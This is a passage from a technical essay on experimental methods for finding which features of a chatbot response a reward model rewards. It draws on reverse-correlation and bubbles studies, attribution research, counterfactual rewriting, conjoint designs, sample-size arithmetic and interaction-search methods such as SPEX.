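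The method misses undesirable features in the same way. If the toy model took away 4 points for an insult, a polite base response would score well partly because it contained no insult, and deleting sentences from it would never reveal this. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) study the same gap in methods for explaining image-recognition networks. In one example, a network identifies an Irish setter partly by the absence of other breeds' snouts. An explanation that highlights parts of a setter photograph can't highlight a snout that isn't in it. The researchers therefore show the network pictures of other things, some of which contain such a snout, and look for features that lower the "setter" output.

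The equivalent for bubbles is to use many different base responses. Once one of them ends with "Hope this helps!", the toy experiment returns 3 for that phrase. This helps only with features that appear in the collection, so the experimenter will probably learn more from base responses from several chatbots, including some bad ones, than from a hundred polished answers from the same one.

### Does hiding most of the stimulus change the observer?

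Murray and Gold's other objection, which they thought more serious, is that people who see only fragments may use whatever fragment they get, including parts they would ignore in the whole picture. Gosselin and Schyns had checked for this in 2001 by showing people whole faces, faces reduced to the helpful regions, and faces reduced to the unhelpful ones. People did about as well with the helpful regions as with the whole face. But Murray and Gold point out that all three kinds of picture had the same total contrast, so the helpful regions had more contrast alone than in the whole face. They also suggest that people may normally use one or two of several equally good features, and that the bubbles force them to use a different one on each trial. The map would then show all of these features, and people would still do as well with the map's regions as with the whole face.

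To test this, they used Kanizsa figures, in which four discs with a wedge cut out of each seem to mark the corners of a square. Most people see faint edges between the discs where nothing is drawn. Rotating the discs by 10 degrees makes the square look slightly fat or slightly thin, and the observer has to say which. In a second condition, all the wedges point down and to the right, so no illusory square appears and the observer can use only the separate discs. Gold, Murray and two colleagues had already published classification images for both conditions in 2000. With the illusory square, observers used one or two whole vertical sides, including the empty gaps between the discs. With the separate discs, all three observers used just one disc, and five more observers later did the same.

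Three new observers did the task through bubbles, for two or three sessions of 1,200 to 1,500 trials each. The number of bubbles averaged 30 and varied to keep the observers' accuracy at about 71%. With the separate discs, all three now used two or three discs. With the illusory square, one of them used only one disc. The maps were necessarily empty along the illusory edges, because a bubble there shows only a blank area.

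A bubbles image and a classification image measure different things, so they would differ even if observers used the same strategy for both. To account for this, Murray and Gold used their formula to predict, from the old classification images, the bubbles images that the earlier observers would have produced if bubbles hadn't changed their strategies. The predictions didn't match the new maps either. The experiment had only three observers and compared them with different people, but the difference with the separate discs was consistent in all three.

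Gosselin and Schyns replied with experiments of their own. In one, people's strategies for identifying faces looked roughly the same with bubbles as with added noise. In another, the contrast that people needed fell steadily as the number of bubbles rose, which Gosselin and Schyns took as a sign of a constant strategy. They also argued that bubbles resemble ordinary life, where objects often block our view of other objects. In their rejoinder, Murray and Gold say that the reply miscalculated the classification image in the first experiment, and that the second used 400 to 700 tiny bubbles, whereas earlier studies had used around 25 larger ones. With hundreds of tiny holes, some of every large region is visible on every trial, so people have much less reason to switch from one feature to another. They also object that we rarely look at faces through 25 small holes in ordinary life. Their main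 argument is that finding one task in which bubbles don't change strategies doesn't refute the evidence that they do in another. They add that the reply doesn't discuss the results with the discs as evidence of changed strategies.

That shows it can happen, but not how often. A comparison by Muzellec and colleagues provides some evidence that bubbles can also pick out part of what people use when they see the whole picture. They cut each photograph down to the regions that the bubbles had marked as useful, and compared people's errors on these with their errors on the full photographs. The correspondence was 0.56, against 0.38 for photographs with only the background removed, even though people were more accurate on the latter.

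A reward model can't switch strategies during an experiment, but Murray and Gold's worry still applies, because even a fixed calculation can give a sentence a different effect when its neighbours are missing. If the list in the toy model added its point only when the correct answer was visible, the list's measured effect would equal the share of trials on which the answer was visible. If that share were a half, the list would seem to be worth 0.5 points, although deleting it from the full response would lower the score by a whole point.

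Redundant text has the opposite problem. Suppose a response gives the correct answer at the start and again in a summary, and the model awards 2 points if either copy is visible. Deleting one copy from the full response doesn't change the score. With bubbles, as with the discs, each copy seems to matter because it sometimes appears without the other.

| Share of trials with the other piece visible | Effect of a list that needs the answer | Effect of each copy of a repeated answer |
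|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0 |

The reward model is the same in every row, and only the amount the experimenter chose to hide differs. That choice can make the list look nearly worthless or make a repeated answer look unimportant.

For pictures, Murray and Gold suggest a gentler mask that multiplies the contrast of each pixel by a random number close to 1, with a standard deviation of perhaps 0.1, so that the whole picture stays visible on every trial. For a linear observer, this recovers the same information as ordinary bubbles. Murray and Gold note that the many tiny bubbles in the reply are much the same idea, so the two sides were closer than the tone of the exchange suggests.

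Each sentence is either kept or deleted, so an experimenter who wants a smaller perturbation can keep each one 90% of the time instead of half the time. Each sentence's measured effect will then be close to the effect of deleting only that sentence from the full response. The 90% setting is better for explaining why that particular response got its score. It is bad for finding out whether the model rewards correct answers at all, since in the example with two copies, each copy would seem to be worth only 0.2 points. It makes sense to run the experiment at both settings. If the reward model added up a fixed contribution from each sentence, the two runs would give the same effects, so a sentence whose effect changes must interact with others.

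## What to vary in a text response

A word can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel can, because a response is a string of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, with nothing in between. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) points out that the smallest possible step is to swap a token for its nearest neighbour. Even that can reverse the meaning, as when "This drug is now safe for children" becomes "This drug is not safe for children."

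Completely random text is no better. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* scores every one-token answer, which is feasible because the models' vocabularies contain only about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. But even the smaller vocabulary allows about 16 billion two-token answers, and nearly all longer strings are gibberish. Developers train reward models on fluent responses, so a model's scores for gibberish are weak evidence of how it scores real answers.

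Between these extremes, text quickly stops looking normal. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) edited 300 Wikipedia passages and measured how well GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, predicted them. The table converts the results into the typical probability GPT-2 gave each token.

| Share of text edited | Random tokens swapped in | Stretch of tokens shuffled | Synonyms swapped in |
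|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |
| 5% | 1 in 122 | 1 in 79 | 1 in 67 |
| 30% | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 410 | 1 in 230 |
| 50% | 1 in 28,000 | 1 in 1,020 | 1 in 430 |

Replacing words with synonyms damages a response least because it keeps most of the grammar and meaning. An experimenter studying normal responses needs changes like this, which alter the text but leave it readable.

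### Noise on the token embeddings

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, to which an experimenter can easily add noise. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to the embedding of every token in a question and its answer to find the points where a small disturbance changes the prediction of the next token. With a reward model, the experimenter could relate the noise to the score. Stein's lemma would then apply exactly, giving the average slope of the score with respect to each number in each embedding.

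Adding noise to the embeddings requires access to the inside of the model, and anyone with that access can compute the gradient directly. A more serious drawback is that the noisy embeddings don't correspond to any text. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares all 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small language model. A typical token differs from its nearest neighbour by at most 0.106 in any one number, and the closest pair differs by at most 0.030. The paper's own noise is around 0.001. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026), noise on the embeddings substantially changed a model's internal representations, but the nearest real token stayed the same every time. Small noise therefore measures how the score responds to changes that no policy could make, since a policy can only write tokens.

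Larger noise moves a word's embedding to a point between words, where there is no token. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) describes feeding models such a point, between the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas". The models treat it as meaningful, but not always in a way that matches human intuition. Gaussian noise also spreads in every direction, whereas *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization* (2022) cites evidence that word embeddings in BERT usually vary locally in fewer than ten directions.

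Embedding gradients are still useful for finding candidates. In one experiment, Chan and colleagues used them to shortlist 50 replacements for a token, then tried each one to see its actual effect. An experimenter could find candidate swaps for a reward model in the same way and base conclusions only on the effects of the swaps actually made.

### Deleting and replacing words

Deleting a word shows how much the score depends on it, given the rest of the response. But it also shortens the response and usually breaks a sentence, and either could change the score by itself. Replacing the word with a placeholder preserves the length but breaks the sentence just as much.

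Researchers who study classifiers call this problem missingness bias. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a network that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumour is still visible. According to *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), the bias can make the output of LIME, a popular attribution method, indistinguishable from random explanations. Sridhar and colleagues find that the bias depends strongly on how much of the input is missing, so they fit a separate linear correction to the model's outputs for each removal rate. The correction moves predictions on incomplete inputs back towards those on complete ones. On one of their three sets of medical images, it reduced their measure of the bias from 0.170 to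 0.009.

A simpler precaution for a reward model is to delete the same number of words every time. Suppose that a response has 100 words, the score is the sum of their contributions, and every gap lowers it by another 0.5 points because the text looks broken. If the experimenter deletes words independently, every word will seem to add 0.5 points more than it does, including words that contribute nothing. If the experimenter deletes exactly ten words each time, every version loses the same 5 points to gaps and has the same number of words. Keeping one word then means deleting another, so a word's measured effect is its own contribution minus the average contribution of the other 99. These effects rank the words correctly but don't show how many points each one adds. The precaution fails if some gaps lower the score more than others, and they probably do, since deleting a verb damages a sentence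 more than deleting "very".

Replacing words with other words avoids gaps, but the result then depends on the replacement as much as on the original. "Excellent" will seem much more valuable if the alternative is "purple" than if it is "good". *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* also reports that more common words tended to score higher, and this effect was statistically significant in all ten reward models when the prompt asked for the "best" thing ever. After the researchers controlled for positive and negative sentiment, it was significant in two of the ten models for that prompt and in eight for the "worst" thing. An experimenter who swaps in rare words could mistake the effect of their rarity for a preference about content.

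A language model can generate replacements that fit the context, and the experimenter can average the score over several of them. The result shows how the original word compares with plausible alternatives. But this method hides the effect of predictable words. In "The capital of France is Paris", a good language model will put "Paris" back nearly every time, so the word that makes the answer correct will seem to have no effect.

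### Dropping whole sentences

Deleting whole sentences leaves the remaining ones grammatical. *ContextCite* (2024) uses this approach to find which parts of a source document led a chatbot to write a particular statement. It removes random sets of sentences, measures how likely the chatbot is to produce the same statement each time, and fits a linear model in which most sentences have a weight of zero. Removing sentences from a response instead, and measuring the reward model's score, would be a text version of the bubbles experiment.

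Deleting whole sentences can still break the connections between those that remain. "This is why you should see a doctor" makes no sense if the sentence with the reason is missing, and a numbered list may jump from step 1 to step 3. Sentence deletion also doesn't solve the problem of length. Deleting a thirty-word sentence always removes thirty words, so no analysis of a single base response can separate the effect of the sentence's content from the effect of its length.

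A filler of the same length can separate the effect of a sentence's content from the effect of its length. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tests whether reward models score stereotypes higher than unrelated sentences. Its control used unrelated sentences from elsewhere in the dataset that matched the stereotypes in length, with an average difference of at most 0.05 words. The results kept the same sign for every model, so length didn't explain them. In a chatbot's response, an unrelated filler might lose points for being irrelevant. A sentence that restates part of the response is a better filler, although a reward model may penalise repetition too. It makes sense to try both kinds and trust the effects that appear whichever is used.

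### How face researchers kept their stimuli realistic

Face researchers had a similar problem with pixel noise. Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov (2022), in *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, point out that noise makes the pictures blurry and that participants are unlikely to believe they show real people. This matters because earlier research found weaker effects when people judged the trustworthiness of computer-generated faces than when they judged real ones. Albohn and colleagues use StyleGAN, a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a photorealistic face. Varying these numbers instead of the pixels lets an experimenter change a face in many ways while it still looks like a photograph. In an earlier study they describe, over 4,150 people gave more than a million judgements of 1,004 such faces, which the researchers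 used to model 34 perceived attributes, including trustworthiness and masculinity.

The same idea works for other stimuli. *A Generative Model of Natural Texture Surrogates* (2015) proposes drawing independent Gaussian numbers and converting them into the settings of a texture generator. The textures look fairly natural, while the Gaussian numbers keep the statistical properties that make reverse correlation easy to analyse. Tuttösi, Yeung and colleagues (2024) did something similar with speech in *Mmm whatcha say?*. They generated a phrase with text-to-speech software, ended it with an artificial word halfway between "pill" and "peel", then randomly varied the pitch and speed every tenth of a second within the range of natural speech. With 250 trials per listener, they found that the speed of the phrase up to a second before the final word affected which word people heard.

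All these experiments randomize a description of the stimulus and use a generator to turn it into something realistic. For text, the description can be a set of attributes, such as "contains a list" or "admits uncertainty", and the generator can be a language model that rewrites the response to match.

### What a rewriter changes by accident

If a rewrite changed only one attribute, the change in score would be that attribute's effect on that response. But language models make other changes too, even when told not to. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this problem and presents a way to cancel much of the resulting error.

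In one experiment, researchers added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter of a review presumably doesn't affect a reward model's score. One review with typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6. The researchers asked GPT-4o to rewrite it to begin with a consonant and change nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6, so a simple before-and-after comparison suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote this version to begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of 0, as the researchers expected.

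For a response y that has the attribute, the estimate is therefore

effect = r(y rewritten without the attribute, then with it again) − r(y rewritten without the attribute).

For a response that lacks the attribute, the rewriter adds it and then removes it, and the experimenter subtracts the second rewrite's score from the first's. Averaging these differences over many responses gives the attribute's average effect on the score.

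To see why this works, suppose that the score is the sum of two parts, A for the attribute and S for everything that the rewriter changes by accident. This assumes that the accidental changes don't interact with the attribute in the score. Both texts in the comparison have been through the rewriter, so if its accidental changes don't depend on whether it is adding or removing the attribute, S has the same average in both texts and cancels, leaving A(with) − A(without).

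As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the error grew for both the before-and-after comparison and a naive comparison of original reviews that did and didn't begin with a vowel, but it stayed near zero for the double rewrite. In a second test, they replaced the reward model with a classifier that judges whether a review is positive, which shouldn't depend on length. They selected about 9,000 reviews in different proportions, until all the positive ones were long and all the negative ones short. As the proportions changed, the naive estimate of the effect of length changed greatly, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, and the double-rewrite estimate hardly changed.

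With real reward models too, naive comparisons gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewrites did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the apparent preference of reward models for long answers may come mainly from the naive comparisons. In one of their examples, a short, sloppily written answer about video games scored 0.117, a longer rewrite scored 0.155, and a shortened version of that rewrite scored 0.147. About four fifths of the 0.038 gain from the first rewrite remained after GPT-4o made the answer short again, presumably because the writing was still tidier.

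Rewriting is affordable, at about $60 to produce both rewrites for 25,000 reviews, but its assumptions are harder to satisfy. A rewriter may add facts when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one, so these accidental changes don't cancel. Some attributes also don't make sense for every response. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, the result described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". They found no objective test of rewrite quality and relied on reading the results.

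An attribute can also sound like a convincing explanation and turn out not to affect the score. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, had GPT-4o suggest behaviours that might explain why one response scored higher than another. They then added each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Across three reward models, only 35% to 38% of the suggestions changed the score in the expected direction both times. Some of the others may have failed because of poor rewriting, but the low share is a good reason to test attributes instead of trusting a list of plausible ones. (Wang and colleagues automate the whole search, with language models that propose possible biases and then test them.)

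### Using the policy's own samples

An experimenter can avoid artificial edits by having the policy answer the same prompt many times, then relating the features of its answers to their scores. The text is realistic, and it is what the reward model will score during training. But the features aren't assigned at random. Longer answers may also contain more facts, lists and caveats, and the experimenter can't tell from the scores alone which of these the reward model responds to.

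*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plots length against score for 4,000 such answers and finds a strong correlation. *One Bias After Another* reports weaker rank correlations, from 0.27 to 0.37, for several reward models. Given the results of Reber and colleagues, neither finding necessarily measures the effect of length itself.

Regression can adjust for other features if the experimenter has measured them. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) tried to reduce the empathy of a chatbot's answers by altering its internal state, and one of GPT-4o's empathy scores fell by 0.40 points. Controlling for length and prompt shrank the drop to 0.13, which was no longer statistically significant. Most of the original drop seems to have come from length, since GPT-4o scored longer answers higher. Experimenters can also compare only answers of nearly equal length. *reWordBench* (2025) compares pairs that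 differ by at most three tokens, but that leaves only 100 to 250 pairs in each test. Neither approach removes the influence of unmeasured features.

Natural samples are therefore a good place to look for candidate attributes, but weak evidence of what causes a high score. (How features and scores vary together in these samples also matters for predicting what training will reinforce, which is a separate question.)

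### Randomising several attributes at once

Political scientists use conjoint experiments, a well-tested method, to separate features that normally occur together. People choose between invented profiles, such as two election candidates, whose age, party, profession and other attributes vary at random. A candidate's age then has no systematic connection with party, even if the two are correlated in real life.

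Conjoint experiments usually estimate the average marginal component effect, which Hainmueller and colleagues introduced in 2014. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the change in the probability that people choose a profile when one attribute changes, averaged over the settings of all the others. This is a main effect, and a difference in means estimates it as it would any other.

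*MoCa* (2023) lists three assumptions behind this kind of analysis. Earlier profiles must not affect later answers, the order of profiles must not matter, and the experimenter must assign the attributes at random. A reward model that scores one response at a time automatically meets the first two. The third depends on the experimenter, and *MoCa* may not meet it, because its stories come from earlier psychology experiments and were not randomly generated. Natural samples from a policy also lack randomly assigned attributes.

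Random assignment also creates combinations that a policy would rarely produce, such as a technical answer that opens with a compliment. If attributes interact, their average effects will depend on how often such combinations appear. Including each attribute with 50% probability gives the most precise estimates, but an experimenter who cares about typical responses can include the rare combinations less often and use regression to account for the resulting correlations between attributes.

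### A complete design

The experiment below combines these remedies.

The prompts should be 200 questions that call for a short explanation or advice. They should exclude any question for which one of the attributes makes no sense, because the rewriter will produce awkward phrases such as clothes of "annoyingly the same size".

**Attributes.** *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists 87 attributes, and *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) gathers others by asking a language model why one response might have scored higher than another. Many of these, such as "clarity" and "coherence", are too vague to switch on and off cleanly. The eight in the table are easier to check.

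| Attribute | Off | On | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | wrong | correct | compare with the notes |
| Format | paragraphs | bulleted list | look for bullets |
| Uncertainty | no hedge | one hedge | ask a second model |
| Example | none | one example | ask a second model |
| Compliment | none | praises the question | ask a second model |
| Closing offer | none | offers more help | ask a second model |
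| Vocabulary | everyday | technical | ask a second model |
| Length | 140–160 words | 240–260 words | count the words |

Varying length as a separate attribute keeps it from correlating with the other attributes. The extra words should restate existing points without adding new ones. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses longer paraphrases with the same meaning to separate a passage's length from whether a person or a machine wrote it.

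For each prompt, a coin flip sets each of the eight attributes on or off in one version, and a mirror version reverses every setting. Repeating this eight times gives 16 versions per prompt and 3,200 in total, though whether that is enough depends on the size of the effects. The mirror versions ensure that each attribute is on in exactly half of each prompt's versions. They also keep interactions between two attributes out of the main effects, because reversing both attributes leaves the product of their settings unchanged.

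The experimenter reduces a good answer to each prompt to plain notes and adds one plausible but wrong main claim. The same language model then writes all 16 versions from these notes, with instructions that specify all eight settings. Because the model writes every version, its general habits affect them all, as in the double rewrite. Starting from notes also keeps the style of the original answer from affecting some versions more than others.

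A language model other than the rewriter should check each version's attributes without seeing the rewriting instructions. If an attribute is wrong, the rewriter should try again, up to a fixed number of times. Versions that still fail should be kept, because discarding them could make the attributes correlated again. This would happen if, for instance, the rewriter often failed to combine a hedge with a correct claim. Every version should be analysed by its assigned settings, even if the rewriter didn't follow them. If 95% of the versions assigned a list have one, and so do 5% of the others, a list that is worth 1 point will appear to be worth 0.9. Dividing by 0.95 − 0.05 corrects this. The checks should also cover accidental changes, such as versions with an example being longer than those without.

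**Regression.** Code each attribute a as ½ when it is on and −½ when it is off, and fit

score = average for the prompt + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + … + β₈a₈ + error.

Each β is the main effect of one attribute, in points of score. Each prompt needs its own average because only score differences between responses to the same prompt are meaningful. Adding the 28 pairwise products of the attributes measures how much each attribute changes the effect of another.

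Suppose the correct claim raises the score by an estimated 0.5 points, and the compliment and closing offer by 0.3 each. If the attributes don't interact, a wrong answer with both pleasantries will score higher than a correct answer with neither. Before drawing that conclusion, the experimenter should repeat the rewriting with a language model from another developer. If the compliment's effect disappears, it probably came from some other change the first model made whenever it added a compliment.

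## How many scored responses an experiment needs

The design in the previous section uses 3,200 scored responses. That may be too few or far more than necessary, depending on how many features vary at once and how much their effects differ between prompts. Researchers who study people have had to consider how many responses they need for longer, because participants get tired.

### What experiments with people needed

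Reverse correlation studies of people's mental images have used from 390 to 20,000 trials. Lick, Carpinella and colleagues (2013), in *Reverse-correlating mental representations of sex-typed bodies*, tested how many trials such a study needs. They showed 36 students up to 700 pairs of noisy pictures of the same body, seen from behind, and asked which picture in each pair looked more like a woman. After 100, 300, 500 and 700 trials, they averaged the noise in the pictures each student had chosen and, separately, the noise in the rejected ones. A second group of 369 people then judged whether the resulting bodies were male or female.

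| Trials | Averages of chosen pictures judged female | Averages of rejected pictures judged male |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 74% |
| 300 | 63% | 80% |
| 500 | 65% | 80% |
| 700 | 65% | 82% |

Raters leaned towards answering "male", but they called 55% of the selected averages female and only 26% of the rejected ones, so 100 trials were enough for a recognisable difference. The improvement from 100 to 300 trials was statistically significant, but the small gains after that were not. Lick and colleagues suggest 300 trials as a good compromise for pictures of this kind.

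That number can't be carried over directly to a reward model. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so it fell by another third between 300 and 700 trials. The raters could recognise a waist and hips without that extra precision, but an experimenter needs it to tell whether a compliment is worth more points than a correct answer.

Starting from a good base image reduces the number of trials even further. Albohn and colleagues explain that early experiments used pure noise and typically took thousands of trials per participant, and that adding a blurred base face reduced this to several hundred. A base response serves the same purpose for text, because the experiment doesn't have to rely on random tokens happening to form a sentence.

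The type of noise also affects how many trials an experiment needs. In *Psychophysical Reverse Correlation Experiments are Accelerated via Novel Tailored Noise Generation*, Duwell and Greenberg (2025) say visual experiments usually need 5,000 to 10,000 trials. When they gave the noise the same mixture of coarse and fine detail as the base images, simulated observers produced interpretable results within 1,000 trials. But the choice of noise also affected which features stood out, so using tailored noise to reduce the number of trials narrows what an experiment can find.

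A third way to reduce the number of responses needed is to whiten the stimuli, which means adjusting them before the experiment so that no two pictures are correlated. Randomly drawn pictures resemble one another slightly by chance, so some trials partly repeat others. Compton, Roop and colleagues (2022), in *Stimulus whitening improves the efficiency of reverse correlation*, tested whitening by simulating an experiment in which people had looked for the letter S in pure noise. With 5,000 whitened pictures, they recovered the simulated observer's template as accurately as with 40,000 ordinary ones. The advantage was greatest when there were about as many pictures as pixels, and it tended to disappear when pictures far outnumbered pixels.

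These simulations used simple averaging, though. Regression also corrects for chance correlations, so fitting one to numerical scores already gives much of the benefit. For on/off changes to text, the experimenter can also choose the versions so that every pair of units appears together in exactly a quarter of them. Existing designs of this kind handle 300 units with 304 versions.

### The price of one weight

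Suppose that a response has n units, each worth w points, and that a coin flip decides whether each unit stays. One unit's measured effect is again the difference between the average scores with and without it, and the other units blur both averages by coming and going at random. The amount of blur determines how many scores, N, the experiment needs:

1. A unit that is worth w points and present half the time adds w²/4 to the variance of the score.
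2. All n units together give the score a variance of about nw²/4.
3. Each average covers N/2 responses, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2 × (nw²/4) / (N/2) = nw²/N.
4. The standard error is the square root of this, w√(n/N). The effect w is therefore z standard errors from zero when N = z²n.

With 300 units and a threshold of four standard errors, the experiment needs 4,800 scores. The size of w doesn't affect this number, because a larger w increases the signal and the noise by the same factor.

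When the weights differ, the number of scores needed to detect a unit of weight w is z² times the sum of all the squared weights, divided by w². Suppose one unit is worth 10 points and the other 299 are worth 1 point each. Detecting the large one takes about 64 scores, while detecting a small one takes about 6,400. The small ones need more scores than they would without the large one, because its weight adds to the sum of squares.

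If the reward model returns only pass or fail, with the cut-off at the median score, the experiment needs π/2 times as many scores, about 7,500. With many units, the underlying scores roughly follow a normal curve with standard deviation s = w√n/2. Adding w points moves a share w/(s√(2π)) of the responses over the cut-off, and the standard error of the difference between two pass rates near 50% is 1/√N. Setting this share equal to z standard errors gives N = (π/2)z²n. If only 10% of responses pass, the same calculation gives about 14,000 scores.

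Averaging wastes information because it treats the effects of the other units in a response as noise. The experimenter knows exactly which units each response contained, so regression can subtract those effects. If the score is an exact weighted sum, there are 301 unknowns (300 weights and a constant), and 301 suitably different responses determine them all without error.

Real reward models also respond to combinations of units. A regression on the units' separate effects can't explain what the combinations contribute, so that part of the score acts like noise, even though the model has no internal noise. Let E be the share of the variance in scores that the separate effects explain. Averaging then takes about z²n/E scores, and regression takes about n + z²n(1 − E)/E.

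| Variance explained by separate effects | Scores needed with averaging | Scores needed with regression |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4,800 | 301 |
| 80% | 6,000 | 1,500 |
| 50% | 9,600 | 5,100 |
| 20% | 24,000 | 19,500 |

The efficiency of regression depends on the reward model being close to additive. An experimenter can easily check whether it is by fitting the regression on some of the responses and measuring how well it predicts the scores of the rest.

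An experiment can need even fewer scores if most units have no effect. The LASSO, a form of regression, penalizes the total size of the weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero. If only k of the n units have any effect, methods of this kind can find them with on the order of k log(n/k) scores. For 10 active units among 300, k log(n/k) is 34, and after multiplying by a small constant, an experimenter might need about a hundred scores.

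The logarithm comes from counting possibilities. There are about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 10 units out of 300. The answer to a well-chosen yes/no question halves the number of remaining possibilities, so 61 such questions are enough to identify the right one. A numerical score can provide more information than a single yes/no answer.

If 100 of the 300 units matter, the expression rises to 110, and the saving over ordinary regression is small once the constant is included. Many small effects also act as noise when the experimenter assumes there are none. Compton and colleagues warn that any assumption of this kind biases the result when it is wrong. Assuming that only ten words in a chatbot's answer affect its score would be risky, but it is much more plausible that only ten of 300 named attributes do.

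### Pairs, substitutions and rare features

All these figures are for separate effects, not interactions. A response of 300 tokens has 44,850 pairs of tokens, so a regression with a term for every pair needs more than 45,000 scores even if nothing else affects the result. There are also about 4.5 million groups of three tokens.

Replacing tokens requires more scored responses than deleting them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 15 million ways to change a single token in a 300-token response. If the experimenter filled every position at random, every response would be gibberish, and each substitution would appear about once in 50,000 responses. Seeing each one a hundred times would take five million scored responses.

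Sparse recovery doesn't help in this experiment because the k log(n/k) rule assumes that every score carries some information about every unit. That is true when each unit is present about half the time, but when a substitution appears once in 50,000 responses, nearly all the scores contain no information about it. In general, the number of scores needed to detect a feature that appears in a share q of the responses is proportional to 1/[q(1 − q)]. A feature that appears in 1% of responses takes about 25 times as many scores as one that appears in half of them, and one that appears in 0.1% takes about 250 times as many.

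Some features almost never appear through random variation. If a coin flip decides whether to triple each space in a 200-word response, the chance of tripling all 199 is about one in 10⁶⁰. The experiment can still detect a preference about triple spacing if each tripled gap changes the score by the same small amount, because each gap is tripled in about half the versions. But if the score changes only when every gap is tripled, random variation will almost never reveal it. The experimenter would have to include "triple spaces throughout" as a single switch, which means thinking of it first or finding it through a different kind of search.

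The best argument for varying sentences or attributes instead of words is that it requires fewer scored responses. Twenty sentences have only 190 pairs, and even simple averaging needs just 320 scores to detect one of twenty equal effects at four standard errors. However, the experimenter no longer learns which word in a sentence mattered.

### Searching for interactions without trying them all

Two recent methods find interactions among hundreds of words without testing every combination. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) starts by using a Fourier transform to rewrite a model's output as a sum of contributions, one for every possible set of units. A set's contribution is the average output over all versions of the text, after flipping the sign of the output whenever an odd number of the set's units are missing. This average is half the main effect for a single unit and a quarter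 of the interaction for a pair.

With 300 units there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible sets, but usually only a few have a large contribution. SPEX exploits this as follows:

1. It scores batches of versions whose patterns of missing units make the contributions collapse into a few hundred totals. Most totals then include at most one large contribution.
2. It shifts the patterns and scores them again. Each shift reverses the sign of a contribution or leaves it alone, depending on which units belong to its set.
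3. It works out the set from the sequence of reversals. An error-correcting code, the kind of code that protects data on noisy channels, makes this possible even when small contributions obscure some of the signs.

With the settings that Kang and colleagues used, SPEX needs roughly 3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log₂ n model calls for a text of n words. For 300 words this is about 32,000 calls, fewer than the number of word pairs, even though SPEX can also find interactions among up to about five words. Earlier methods for measuring interactions could handle only about 20 inputs, while SPEX handles about 1,000.

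Kang and colleagues measured accuracy by hiding random words and checking how well each method predicted the model's output. On long texts, SPEX was up to 20% more accurate than methods that give each word a separate effect. They give the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where those methods assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails" individually, although the words are positive only as a pair. In another test, SPEX identified the three sentences out of 128 that people had marked as necessary for answering a question. They acknowledge that SPEX can fail when many interactions matter, and that it may need too many calls for expensive models.

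*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of calls by using a second observation, that when a large set of words has a strong interaction, the smaller sets inside it usually have strong effects too. In two tasks, when a single word was dropped from a set with one of the strongest interactions, the remaining set was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time. This pattern suits gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. ProxySPEX hides random words, trains the trees to predict the model's output, and then extracts the interactions from the trees without further calls to the model. About 200 contributions were enough to reproduce what the trees had learned.

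Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX matches the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the calls. They estimate that SPEX needs about 20,000 calls for 100 inputs. In their main comparison they used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n calls, which is about 4,900 to 19,800 for a 300-word text. As the number of calls grew, the accuracy of the LASSO levelled off while that of ProxySPEX kept improving, and ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more accurate on average. The levelling off means that separate effects can't fully describe these models, no matter how much data one collects.

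In the test most similar to a reward model, a small classifier scored how positive film reviews of 256 to 512 words were. The method should therefore transfer to reward models, as long as their scores depend on a similarly small number of interactions. Each analysis would still only describe how the model scores one response with parts of it removed. Even at 4,900 scores per analysis, covering 200 base responses would take almost a million scores.

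### More versions or more prompts

An experimenter with a fixed budget can score many versions of a few responses or a few versions of many. Suppose there are P prompts with m scored versions each. A feature's effect differs from one prompt to another with variance τ², and σ²/m is the error in measuring it on a single prompt. The variance of the estimated average effect is then

τ²/P + σ²/(Pm).

Extra versions shrink only the second term. Once that term is small, the experimenter knows the effect on these prompts very precisely but has learned little about prompts in general.

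For the design with eight attributes, suppose that τ is 0.5 points, and that everything apart from the attribute of interest gives the versions of one response a standard deviation of 1 point. Comparing two halves of m versions then has a variance of 4/m, so σ² = 4. Here are four ways to spend 3,200 scores:

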